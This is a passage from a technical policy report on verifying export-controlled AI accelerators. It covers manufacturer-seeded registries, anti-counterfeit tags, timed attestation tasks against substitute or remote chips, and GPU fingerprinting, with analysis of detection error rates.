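All three errors are easy to make in a registry that buyers fill in, and the buyer has the strongest reason to make them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty with his company Hao Global in October 2025, exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. He had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 of the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

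In another case, prosecutors say a company called Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate transaction, though a registry form would have accepted its name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* links the company to an alleged conspiracy that sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025.

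The maker records a chip's serial number, model and public key before any customer is involved. If the registry starts from that list, buyers can claim entries but not add any. An invented serial number matches no entry, nobody can claim the same number twice, and the maker has already filled in the model. To claim an entry, the buyer would switch on the accelerator and have it sign a challenge with the private key that matches the recorded public key.

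Chip makers already do part of this. The German company Infineon puts a cryptographic key into its chips at the factory, so customers can confirm their origin even without a paper trail. Erik Wood of Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that in 2020 the company also studied a more elaborate tracking plan, with final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms. The plan would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5, and Infineon dropped it. An extra $3 would hardly matter for an H100, which cost Hsu about $23,000 on the Lenovo figures, although the added cost would be higher for a larger, more complex chip.

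A maker's list doesn't show where a chip is, because the maker may know only its direct customer. Its sales records can also be wrong if a customer lies. Forte and Chakraborty's *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2018) summarizes a 2013 dispute in which Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, accused the manufacturer Flextronics of lying in this way. Flextronics allegedly bought 50,000 parts at the low price Xilinx gave to a preferred customer, Airvana, which needed only 10,000, and the other 40,000 allegedly went to a different company at a higher price. Xilinx's own records would have listed all 50,000 parts as Airvana's, and only a count of what Airvana received could have shown that 40,000 were missing.

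A registry can limit false entries by requiring every seller to record a transfer and every buyer to confirm it with signed replies from the chips. A false entry would then require either dishonest parties at both ends of a sale or chips that arrived and were later moved. Location checks would be needed to catch the second case.

### Checking the package itself

When an accelerator can't sign a reply, a laboratory can examine its package instead. Guin and colleagues describe starting with a magnifier, which can reveal old markings under new ones or heat sink marks on a supposedly new part. X-rays can then show the wrong die or missing wires without anyone opening the package, and would probably have exposed the relabeled RTX 4090s. But these inspections only show whether the package matches a known genuine one, and identifying the individual unit requires a mark that nobody can copy.

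Researchers at Purdue University have proposed random patterns of gold nanoparticles. The maker photographs the pattern when the chip is new and stores the positions *r* of the particles. A computer then works out the distance between every pair of particles, *i* and *j*:

Dᵢⱼ = |rᵢ − rⱼ|

The distances between the particles stay the same if an inspector rotates or shifts the package under the microscope. But heat and wear move the particles a little, so the software has to distinguish ordinary aging from tampering. Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, trained a neural network called RAPTOR to do this using the 56 largest particles in each pattern.

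RAPTOR classified 97.6% of simulated particle patterns correctly. A simple formula that averages the distance from each particle to its nearest neighbor in the later pattern reached 91.2%, and two older methods reached 54.9% and 58.2%. A computer generated all the test patterns and simulated both wear and tampering, in which an attacker tears the surface and fills the gap with new particles. Wilson and colleagues also took 40 microscope images of real gold particles, but these were on bare silicon, not chip packages, and required a laboratory microscope at 1,500 times magnification. Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* (2024) calls RAPTOR a proof of concept.

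Even at its simulated accuracy, RAPTOR would raise many false alarms in practice. Wilson and colleagues don't say how its errors divide between missed tampering and false alarms. If both rates were 2.4%, an inspector who examined 10,000 packages, 10 of them tampered with, would catch nearly all 10 but wrongly flag about 240 others. Only 4% of the flagged packages would have been tampered with. RAPTOR could select packages for closer examination, but a regulator couldn't penalize an owner on its result alone.

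RAPTOR's test also didn't cover copying. *Optical nano artifact metrics using silicon random nanostructures* (2016) reports copying tests on a different kind of tag, made of tiny pillars that collapse at random during manufacture. The researchers measured genuine tags, made five kinds of physical copy from the measurements, and found that the copies' height statistics differed significantly from the originals'. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it covers only copies that one team could make a decade ago. Tags may also become cheaper to read. *Self-assembled physical unclonable function labels based on plasmonic coupling* (2023) describes nanoparticle labels that an inspector can read with inexpensive 3D-printed equipment.

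DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose an electronic tag for its SHIELD program: a tiny security chip, or "dielet", placed inside the package of another chip (DARPA, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*). In 2015 it awarded three companies a total of $23.2 million for the program (Defense One, *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program*, 2015). DARPA promised "100 percent assurance" against recycled, overproduced, substandard and falsely marked parts. The target cost was less than a penny per dielet (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Northrop Grumman zeroes-in on technologies to protect military from counterfeit electronics*).

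Bernstein, Kane and Lantman's *SHIELD* (2018) presents the version built by the research institute SRI International. The dielet is 100 micrometers square and holds a 256-bit secret key. The factory programs the key while the dielet is still on its wafer and stores a copy on a server. An inspector holds a reader, connected to a phone or tablet, close to the package. The reader powers the dielet by radio and passes it a challenge from the server. The check takes one or two seconds. SRI demonstrated it in a packaged Xilinx chip.

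For accelerator tracking, the dielet's main attraction is that it can be read when the host chip is off or dead. An officer could check servers in a warehouse without powering them on, as long as she could reach the packages, which normally sit under heat sinks. She would learn only that the dielet was there, so a burned-out H100 would pass, and so would any other chip if someone had moved the dielet to its package.

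DARPA expected this attack and wanted dielets too fragile to remove intact, with unpowered sensors that would register an attempt to desolder or open the host chip. The program is now complete, but Bernstein and colleagues' presentation gives no error rates and describes no attempts to remove a dielet.

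## Can a chip prove that it is a full working accelerator?

An H100 with most of its memory dead might still pass a signed check, so a checker who wants to know whether the computing power is at the declared site has to give the accelerator some work. In performance-bound attestation, the accelerator receives a challenge and must complete a hard, timed task before it signs. Only a complete working accelerator can finish the task before the deadline.

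No export rule yet requires a chip to prove that it is a full working accelerator. The closest working examples come from research on untrusted GPUs and from marketplaces that rent out strangers' GPUs, where some suppliers have listed hardware they don't own.

### The challenge, the task and the deadline

A full check could run as follows:

1. The server sends the accelerator a random seed, and the accelerator fills nearly all its memory with data computed from the seed.
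2. At a time the owner can't predict, the server sends a new random number and starts its clock.
3. The accelerator reads through its memory in an order that depends on the new number and on the data it has already read. It also multiplies large matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI models.
4. It combines the results into one short hash and signs the hash with its device key.
5. The server stops its clock when the answer arrives, then checks the signature, the answer and the time.

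The server sends a seed because sending 80 GB of data over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than a minute. A device with too little memory could exploit this by storing half the data and recomputing the rest from the seed when needed. The method used to fill the memory must therefore make recomputing a missing block much slower than reading it. Argon2, a function designed to protect passwords, works roughly this way because each block depends on earlier ones.

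The deadline *T* is the network round trip *L*, plus the time *W* that an honest accelerator needs for the task, plus a tolerance *ε* for normal variation:

T = L + W + ε

A device that works at a fraction *q* of the honest speed needs W / q for the task. It misses the deadline if

q < W / (W + ε)

If a task takes an honest chip 100 milliseconds and the tolerance is 20 milliseconds, any device running below 83% of the honest chip's speed fails. Making the task ten times as long with the same tolerance raises the cutoff to 98%.

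The next table compares how long five Nvidia devices would take to read 80 GB, the full memory of an H100, and to multiply two square matrices with 32,768 rows, which requires about 70 trillion operations. The times are calculated from published peak speeds, so real ones would be longer. The last column assumes a separate deadline for each task, 20% above the H100's time.

| Device | Memory | Reading 80 GB | One multiplication | Against the H100's deadlines |
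|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, server module | 80 GB | 24 ms | 71 ms | Passes both |
| A100 | 80 GB | 39 ms | 226 ms | Fails both |
| H20 | 96 GB | 20 ms | 475 ms | Passes on memory, fails on arithmetic |
| RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB | 48 GB | About 1,000 ms | 213 ms | Fails both |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 192 GB | 10 ms | About 30 ms | Passes both |

The check needs both tasks because the H20, a weakened accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, reads memory faster than an H100 but does arithmetic less than a sixth as fast. The rebuilt gaming card fails the memory task because 32 GB of the data doesn't fit and has to come from the host computer over a much slower connection. The memory task would also expose an H100 with one of its five memory stacks dead, since fetching 16 GB from the host would add about a quarter of a second.

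The honest time W also depends on the product. The plug-in version of the H100 reads memory at about 2 TB per second instead of 3.35, so it needs 40 milliseconds for a full pass. A signed report looks the same for both products, so the registry has to record which product each entry describes. If the checker gave every H100 the plug-in card's deadline, an A100 would pass the memory task.

### Checking the answer

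The server has to know the correct answer, which is difficult. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) reports that a job can't be checked by rerunning it and looking for an exact match, because different GPU nodes give slightly different results. A regulator could avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic, which has no rounding, or by keeping its own accelerator of each model.

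For matrices there is a cheaper method, named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. To check a claimed product *C* of two matrices *A* and *B*, the checker picks a random vector *x* of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Bx) = Cx

A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five tests at most one time in 32. For the matrices in the table, five tests take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. But the checker needs the whole matrix C, which is about 4 GB. The accelerator could return a signed hash of C before the deadline and send C afterward. With floating-point numbers, the test also has to allow for small rounding differences.

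### Remote helpers

An owner could cheat by forwarding the challenge. A device that can still sign, such as a badly damaged H100, stays at the declared site. It sends the task to a working accelerator elsewhere and signs the result it gets back.

One pass through an H100's memory doesn't rule out help from a distant machine. Reading 80 GB at 3.35 TB per second takes about 24 milliseconds, and in that time a signal in optical fiber can travel to a machine 2,400 km away and back. That is nearly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. A helper there would roughly double the total time, from 24 to 48 milliseconds, but the server could detect this only if its estimate of the normal network delay were accurate to within 24 milliseconds, which it often isn't on the public internet. Repeating the pass doesn't help, because the round trip still happens only once, and 24 milliseconds is only a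 quarter of a percent of a 10-second task.

The solution is to split the task into rounds and have the part that holds the device key sign the intermediate result at the end of each one. The signature determines which data the next round reads, so a remote helper can't start that round until the signature reaches it. Each round therefore adds a full round trip of delay. For a helper 500 km away, a round trip takes 5 milliseconds, so 100 rounds add 500 milliseconds.

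The extra 500 milliseconds are also easier to detect when each round is shorter. If every round is a full 24-millisecond pass over the memory, the honest run takes 2.4 seconds and the extra time makes it 21% longer. If every round reads only a tenth of the memory, the honest run takes 0.24 seconds and the helper needs three times as long.

Short rounds also limit what a faster helper can do. Let *n* be the number of rounds, *w* the honest time for one round, *s* how many times faster the helper is, and *v* the signal speed in fiber. The helper meets the deadline only if its distance *d* satisfies

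d ≤ (v / 2) × (ε / n + w × (1 − 1 / s))

The term with ε is the tolerance spread over all the rounds. The term with w is the time a faster helper saves in each round and can spend on distance. With a tolerance of 20 milliseconds, the greatest distance at which a helper could pass is:

| Task | Helper is another H100 | Helper is a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| One full pass | 2,000 km | 3,400 km |
| 100 rounds, each a full pass | 20 km | 1,400 km |
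| 100 rounds, each a tenth of the memory | 20 km | 160 km |

This would take some engineering because, in the H100, a small security processor controls the signing key and the compute cores can't use it directly. Software could approximate the scheme today by putting the hash of each round's result where the checker's random number normally goes in a signed report. The time the chip needs to produce a report would then set the shortest useful round. Nvidia could also add the task result to the report itself in a future version.

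Dependent rounds rule out distant helpers but not a helper in the next rack, because a round trip inside a data center takes well under a tenth of a millisecond. An owner could keep one working H100 beside 99 broken ones and have it do the task for each in turn. The server can prevent this by challenging all 100 simultaneously. The task uses the whole memory and all the cores, so one accelerator can't do it for two identities at once without taking about twice as long.

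### SAGE

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) reports the most careful measurements of a timed GPU check. The method is designed to let a customer run code on an untrusted Nvidia A100 and be sure that nobody has altered the code, without relying on any key inside the GPU. The checker, a program in a protected area of the computer's main processor, sends the GPU random challenges.

The GPU then computes a checksum, a number that changes if any part of the checking program's own code does, reading that code in an unpredictable order. An attacker could keep a clean copy of the code and redirect each read to it, but that takes extra instructions. Ivanov and colleagues wrote the program in the GPU's machine code so that it used 99% of the peak instruction rate and nearly all the available registers, which leaves almost no spare time to hide those instructions.

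The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The threshold was 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest reported time for a tampered run, 0.4966 seconds, was over the threshold. About 0.5% of honest runs also exceed the threshold, and the checker repeats those. In a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, about 80 would fail by chance in each round of checks.

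The threshold left 2.3 milliseconds for delays, enough for a round trip to a helper 230 km away. SAGE can work with such a small margin because the checker is in the same machine as the GPU, and messages between them take less than a microsecond. Ivanov and colleagues suggest choosing the length of the task so that the margin stays below the delay to any remote GPU. Network delays to a regulator's server in another city would vary by more than this margin.

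SAGE also leaves most of an accelerator untested. It reads only about half a megabyte of memory, and it uses the ordinary arithmetic units instead of the tensor cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication in AI work. An A100 could pass with nearly all its memory broken. Ivanov and colleagues were checking code, and they assumed that the GPU was complete and that they knew its model and clock speed, all of which are in doubt in chip tracking.

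The fast version can miss even tampering, because an attacker might run an altered program while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To stop this, Ivanov and colleagues made the code change itself as it runs, but that version reached only 75% of the GPU's peak rate because the GPU couldn't load the changed instructions fast enough. Another version reached 100% but took 12.4 seconds, and the main processor needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check the answer. They think GPU makers could fix this with a small hardware change.

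Checking the fast version takes much less computing. The main processor needs 21.6 seconds per answer on the AMD server tested and 102 seconds on the Intel one. One such AMD server could check 100,000 answers in 25 days, and the checking can happen after the accelerators have resumed normal use.

SAGE's checker runs on the owner's computer, so a smuggler would have physical access to it. Ivanov and colleagues leave attacks on the processor's protected area out of scope, although other researchers have repeatedly broken such areas. This weakness matters less in an inspection, where the inspector can connect her own computer to the server, which would also provide the short, steady delays that SAGE needs.

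### Testing memory and tensor cores

A newer study covers the parts that SAGE leaves out. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built four tests for cases where a checker trusts neither the GPU nor the computer it sits in:

| Test | What the GPU does | What the timing depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries many inputs until a memory-heavy hash falls below a target | General cores and memory |
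| Sequential chain | Squares very large numbers over and over, each time starting from the last result | General cores |
| Matrix puzzle | The same kind of search, with matrix multiplications in place of hashes | Tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Hashes parts of a large dataset that it should be holding in its own memory | Memory size and speed |

The time to solve either of the two puzzles depends on luck and varies widely, so the checker needs many samples to judge the GPU's speed. The sequential chain gives much steadier times. In all of these tests, running a language model on the same GPU slowed the answers, and larger models mostly slowed them more. This slowdown suited Monfared and colleagues, who wanted to detect hidden use of a GPU. A tracking check would require the owner to stop other work first, because otherwise a busy accelerator would look like a weak one.

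The memory test is the most useful for tracking. Monfared and colleagues stored a 60 GB dataset on an H100 and sent challenges at random times within two-minute windows. Responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the dataset was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's, and the two sets of response times didn't overlap. The researchers also ran a language model with 72 billion parameters that needed more memory than the dataset left free. This pushed part of the dataset into the host's memory, which the test detected from the delay.

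A gap of 350 milliseconds is easy to detect over a network, but it is that large only because the comparison is with slow memory. If the checker set the threshold in the middle of the gap, a remote H100 with its own copy of the dataset would have about 175 milliseconds for the round trip, enough to answer from 17,500 km away. Monfared and colleagues explicitly accept answers from a different GPU of the same model. That may be fine for measuring use, but in chip tracking a decoy would rely on such answers, so their test would need dependent rounds that involve the device key.

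Rounding errors can help rule out a different GPU model. These errors make exact recomputation fail, but they are stable within one model and differ between models. The GPU runs a fixed calculation, turns the pattern of errors into a key, and uses the key to scramble the dataset before hashing it. An A100 standing in for an H100 would then produce the wrong answer, however fast it was. Monfared and colleagues call this "not a secure binding", since an attacker who knew the H100's pattern could presumably supply it.

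The tests also differ in how much they burden the owner. The puzzles and the sequential chain run continuously, so they raise power use. The hash puzzle and the chain also noticeably slow a language model running alongside them. The memory test has almost no effect on power or speed, but its dataset permanently takes up 60 of the H100's 80 GB. For tracking, it would be better to fill the memory only when a check begins. Monfared and colleagues haven't set thresholds or measured how often their tests pass a bad GPU or fail a good one, so it isn't yet known how many honest owners such a check would flag.

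### Recognising a model by its memory layout

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use timing differently, to find out how a GPU is built. A renter runs a small program that times single reads by each group of cores from 64 places spread across the memory. On a B200, the 148 groups of cores split into two sets of 74, as expected for a package with two compute dies. Reads took 278 clock cycles within a set's own half of the memory and 308 from the other half. An H200 showed a 66/66 split with a similar penalty, and an older V100 showed no split.

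A B200 with only one working die wouldn't show the 74/74 pattern, even if it could still sign. One snapshot takes about 2.5 seconds, so a checker could easily run it alongside a longer task.

But the differences are around 15 billionths of a second, far too small for a remote server to measure with its own clock, so it has to trust the times the owner's machine reports. Somebody who had recorded the pattern from a genuine B200 could send the recording. Alpay and Alpay say their method isn't tamper-proof and describe what it checks "for cooperative hosts". It suits a customer who suspects they are getting a cheaper GPU than the one they are paying for, but a smuggler would have stronger reasons to fake the times.

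### False GPUs on io.net

Computing marketplaces need checks of this kind because a fake GPU is easy to create in a software listing. io.net lets people rent out their GPUs through a network linked to the Solana cryptocurrency. In April 2024 it was about to launch its own token, and suppliers expected free tokens for connecting hardware. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect.

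io.net's own count kept shrinking as it looked harder. The network had recently shown more than half a million nodes, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. After running tests, the company reported 120,000 verified nodes, then found that people had gamed those tests too. Its final figure was around 12,000 real GPUs. So the first round of verification passed about ten times as many devices as really existed. These are the company's figures, and it published them after outsiders had questioned its numbers.

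Some of the fakes were virtual GPUs (software that presents itself as hardware) that people were selling for this purpose. Others used leaked user IDs to make nodes appear on io.net's public map. An accelerator registry that relied on whatever the owner's software reported would be vulnerable to both. The io.net suppliers wanted credit for hardware that never existed and did not need to hide real GPUs, so their listings are closer to phantom registry entries than to decoys for diverted chips.

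### GraVal

Chutes, a company that runs AI models on anonymous suppliers' GPUs, tests the hardware with a program called GraVal. Chutes says every GPU on a newly added server has to pass. GraVal makes the GPU perform a series of matrix multiplications, each following from the one before. The numbers in the matrices depend on information about the device, such as its identifier, and the work needs 95% of the GPU's total memory, according to Chutes' *Miner Resources*.

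The GPU returns only diagonal slices of the matrices, so it has far less data to send. Timing and memory use together show whether the GPU has the speed and memory the supplier claims. A supplier who advertised an H100 but had only a rebuilt 48 GB gaming card would fail, because the task needs 76 GB. An 80 GB A100 would have enough memory, so only the timing would expose it.

GraVal also creates an encryption key from the GPU's identifier and a random challenge. Chutes says that this ties the connection to "the verified physical hardware", and that only the advertised GPU can decrypt the traffic. That claim seems too strong, because the identifier isn't secret and Chutes must be able to work out the same key to encrypt anything with it. Another GPU with enough memory could probably produce the key if given the same identifier and challenge. GraVal can show that a GPU of the right size and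 speed did the work, but a supplier who owns one such GPU might still try to present it as several.

GraVal is hard to judge further from outside because the current version is proprietary, according to Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference*. Secrecy may slow down suppliers who want to cheat, but a regulator couldn't ask owners to accept a test whose error rates nobody outside the company can measure.

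For its most secure service, Chutes checks signed reports from Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs as well as using GraVal. According to TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, the company is moving all its infrastructure to hardware that supports these reports, partly because they make validation easier. The move would bring Chutes closer to what a chip registry would use from the start. But signed reports also have weaknesses, and Monfared and colleagues point to low-cost attacks that have already broken the protected environments they depend on.

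### Overclocking and faster successors

To set a deadline, the checker must know how fast an honest accelerator runs. In SAGE's test, a GPU running about 0.3% faster than expected could have hidden the extra instruction. On an A100 with a top speed of 1,410 megahertz, that is about 4 megahertz. Nvidia's firmware limits how far an owner can raise the clock, but an accelerator with better cooling or a higher power limit can also run faster under load.

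Tracking doesn't need that much precision. A regulator wants to know whether a claimed H100 is really an A100 or a badly damaged H100, and both take far longer to finish the test than normal variation would explain. With a tolerance of 20%, the A100 and the H20 still miss the H100's deadlines, as would any H100 that had lost more than about a sixth of its speed. The tolerance mainly helps owners whose accelerators are slightly damaged and honest owners who limit power to save electricity.

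The timed test will become less useful as newer chips get faster. A B200 already passes an H100's test with time to spare, and regulators can't make the test harder because a real H100 must still pass. Today nobody would waste a B200 on impersonating an H100. But accelerators stay in use for years, and at some point a cheap new chip, perhaps one that needs no export license, will match an H100 on both memory and arithmetic. The timed test would then no longer distinguish the two. The checker would have to rely on the key, which a smuggler would still have to give the new chip, or on signs of the chip model, such as the pattern of rounding errors.

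### Lost working time

The accelerator can't do other work during a test that fills its memory. An H100 exchanges data with its host at up to 64 GB per second, so saving its 80 GB of memory and loading it back takes about 2.5 seconds. Making 100 full passes over the memory takes another 2.4 seconds. Filling the memory with test data takes more time, depending on the method. A monthly test of five or ten seconds hardly affects how much work a single accelerator can do.

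In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, and all of them wait if one stops. Testing the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 one at a time, at five seconds each, would therefore stop the whole cluster for almost 23 hours, while testing them all together would stop it for five seconds. Simultaneous tests also prevent an owner from using one accelerator to answer for many. The owner would only need to pause the job briefly, as operators already do to save progress.

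The owner also has to let the checker's program run on the accelerator. Owners with secret models in memory may not want that, and the checker could use a program it can change at will to spy on them. A fixed, published program in which only the random numbers change would be easier to accept.

### Capability without origin

When a device passes, the checker learns that something at the declared site can do the full work of an H100, and that whatever signed the answer holds the registered key. The checker doesn't learn whether the manufacturer put the key in this die. If somebody extracted the key from a diverted H100 and loaded it into another working H100, the second H100 would pass every test in this section, including the dependent rounds.

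The smuggler's gain would be small, though, because he would have to leave a working H100 behind for every one he diverted. He would gain only if the replacement cost him less than the diverted chip earned, or if the replacement did not have to answer to any registry under its own identity. An H100 that was never registered would meet the second condition, which is another reason to build the registry from the manufacturer's production list. To detect the swap itself, the checker would need an answer that depends on the individual physical chip.

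## Can a chip be recognised by its manufacturing differences instead of a stored key?

A hardware fingerprint is a measurement of small manufacturing differences that a checker uses to recognise a particular chip. If a smuggler loads an extracted device key into another working H100, the fingerprint could expose the swap. Tee and Happel propose using fingerprints instead of keys.

### Why identical chips differ

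No factory makes two transistors or wires exactly alike, so the time a signal takes to cross the same path differs slightly between chips of the same design. Chipmakers also disable some parts of a die. Nvidia's L40 has 144 groups of cores, called streaming multiprocessors, but Nvidia enables only 142, and the disabled pair varies from chip to chip.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measures how long each of the chip's 142 streaming multiprocessors (groups of cores) takes to read from the cache they share. Within one L40, the times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles. A second L40 had almost the same average, 277.8 cycles against 277.5, but a different pattern across the groups, and a classifier told the two cards apart every time. Repeated readings varied by less than 0.01 cycles, far less than the difference between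 the cards.

Two cards are too few to show how often cards would look alike in a fleet of 100,000. Alpay and Başaran think the difference comes from both manufacturing variation and which groups are disabled. The disabled groups alone couldn't distinguish every card in a large fleet, because there are only 10,296 ways to disable two of 144 groups.

According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a good fingerprint should be unique, so that two devices almost never share one, and stable, so that it survives both time and deliberate interference. The rounding errors that Monfared and colleagues used are not unique to each device, because every GPU of the same model produces the same pattern.

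Engineers have long built special circuits for this purpose, called physical unclonable functions or PUFs. *An Attack Resilient PUF-based Authentication Mechanism for Distributed Systems* (2022) describes a common type, the arbiter PUF, in which a signal races down two paths. The challenge *c*, a string of bits, affects how long each path takes, and the circuit outputs one bit that depends on which signal arrives first:

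answer(c) = 1 if t₁(c) < t₂(c), otherwise 0

The factory can't choose the delays *t₁* and *t₂*, and copying the design doesn't copy them. The maker enrolls the chip by sending it many challenges and recording the answers. Later, a checker sends one of the recorded challenges and compares the new answer with the old one. GPU fingerprinting works in much the same way, but it compares the speeds of the GPU's ordinary cores, so it needs no added circuit.

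### From web tracking to chip tracking

GPU fingerprinting of this kind began as a warning about privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) showed that a web page can identify a computer by timing how fast the different parts of its GPU draw simple shapes. Among ten identical PCs with Nvidia graphics cards, the method picked the right one 95.8% of the time. The researchers also swapped the processors, which had built-in GPUs, between two other PCs, and each fingerprint moved with its processor. A registry would want a chip's fingerprint to stay with the chip in the same way after an identity transplant.

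The method did much worse outside the laboratory. Laor and colleagues collected readings from 2,550 volunteers' devices. With ten earlier sets of readings per device, the classifier identified the right device 9.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 0.05% of the time, so the readings did help tell devices apart, but far too weakly to serve as an identity.

Later methods make threads, which are small streams of instructions, compete directly for a shared resource. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren had threads race for a lock. On six identical PCs, their method was 16 times faster than DrawnApart and up to 1.5 times as accurate. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) had threads race to increase a counter and re-identified 70% of devices from a pool of 500. Tee and Happel adapted the counter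 race for accelerators.

### The counter race

In Tee and Happel's program, one thread from each group of cores tries to add one to a shared counter and records the value it found there, which shows its order of arrival. A group with a slightly faster path to the counter tends to arrive earlier. The program repeats this over many rounds and joins the recorded values into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

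If the list were always the same, a smuggler could save it before shipping the chip and send the saved copy at every check. Tee and Happel therefore add a seed, a random number from the server. The seed decides which thread in each group races and how long it waits first, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. A separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds showed a clear separation between seeds. A full scheme would run as follows:

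1. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the program on it with many seeds and records the results.
2. At a later check, the server sends the chip one of those seeds, which it has never used before, and starts its clock.
3. The chip runs the race and returns its list.
4. The server measures how far the list *x* is from each recorded list *y*, and checks the time.

The distance is the sum of the differences between matching entries:

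D(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through an online marketplace and ran the program 10 times per seed on each GPU, using 2 seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used 8 runs for enrolment and the other 2 as later checks, then combined the results over the possible splits. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

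This is the best published evidence on data-center accelerators, and those figures didn't require machine learning. But the intervals can reflect only chance variation between runs, not variation in which 24 GPUs the marketplace supplied. A different batch might have included two that look nearly alike.

### A slow answer hides distance

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas a signature takes milliseconds, so even a small error in the expected running time hides a lot of distance. If a smuggler can run the program a fraction *e* faster than the server expects, the chip can be farther away than it seems by

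d = v × e × W / 2

where *W* is the honest running time and *v* the signal speed in fiber. With W at 2.9 seconds and e at 1%, the slack is 29 milliseconds and d is 2,900 km. A chip in Shenzhen could then appear to answer from Kuala Lumpur. Tee and Happel recognise the danger and mention overclocking and more efficient code as ways to gain time.

To separate Seoul from Qingdao, the server would have to keep the total slack under 6 milliseconds, or about 0.2% of the run. Even without cheating, run times for the carefully tuned SAGE checksum varied by about that much.

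One solution is to split the race into short rounds, as in the timed memory task. If the server sent 100 seeds, each only after the previous answer, every round would take 29 milliseconds and 1% of slack would hide only 29 km of distance. Ordinary variation in network delay would then probably be the larger source of error, as it is for a normal ping. Nobody has shown that such a short race can identify an individual H200. It may be possible, since a race that Laor and colleagues tried on ten desktop PCs took 150 milliseconds and was right 98% of the time.

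### From 24 chips to a whole registry

Let *p* be the chance that the record of one wrong chip matches better than the record of the right one. If the registry holds *N* chips, and each wrong chip has the same independent chance, the probability of a wrong identification is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

To keep P at 1%, p has to fall almost in proportion as the registry grows:

| Chips in the registry | Highest p that keeps wrong identifications at 1% |
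|---|---|
| 24 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The single-run accuracy of 98.8% among 24 GPUs corresponds to a p of about 1 in 1,800. At that rate, accuracy would be about 76% among 500 chips and well under 1% among 10,000. The figure for 500 chips is close to the 70% that Hohentanner and colleagues found. The 100% result for paired runs is more encouraging, but the lower end of its interval allows a p as high as 1 in 1,500. A test on 24 chips therefore can't show whether a method would work for a national registry.

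A registry has an easier job than this, though, because an accelerator claims to be one particular chip and the server can compare its answer with that chip's record alone. A randomly chosen substitute would pass with probability p, but a smuggler with 1,000 H200s could look for the one that most resembles the chip he wants to divert. If p were 1 in 1,500, he would have about an even chance of finding a match. The server could catch this by challenging all 1,000 chips simultaneously, because the lookalike would also have to answer as itself.

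Comparing with one record also requires a threshold for how closely the fingerprints must match. A strict threshold rejects some genuine chips, because their fingerprints occasionally vary a lot from run to run. In *DrawnApart* by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, an extended version of the web-tracking study, the method had to treat about 81% of computers that reported their graphics hardware truthfully as suspicious in order to catch 99% of those that misreported it. A program that runs directly on an accelerator should do far better than one confined to a web browser, but even a 1% false alarm rate would flag 1,000 chips per check in a registry of 100,000.

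More seeds would help. If mistakes on different seeds were independent, a substitute with a 1 in 1,500 chance of passing on one seed would have about a 1 in 3 billion chance of passing on three. But two chips that are physically alike probably resemble each other on many seeds, so the gain is likely to be smaller. Nvidia or a large cloud company could measure it by repeating the experiment on 10,000 accelerators. This would cost almost nothing, because ten runs on each of two seeds take less than a minute per GPU.

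### Topology certificates

For rented GPUs, Alpay and Alpay propose certificates that combine a fingerprint with a location check. The renter's program times each core group's memory reads, summarises the timings as averages and variances, and hashes the summary together with its own code, its settings and a set of network measurements. Anyone can later check the certificate without a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay found that the fingerprint stayed very steady when they ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took a reading about once a minute. The time for a typical group of cores moved by 0.09 clock cycles, and each map of the chip had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. Their test of uniqueness was much weaker. Their classifier separated an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but these are different products with 170 and 188 groups of cores, so counting the groups would have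 been enough to tell them apart. They rely on earlier research by others for evidence that two GPUs of the same model can be distinguished.

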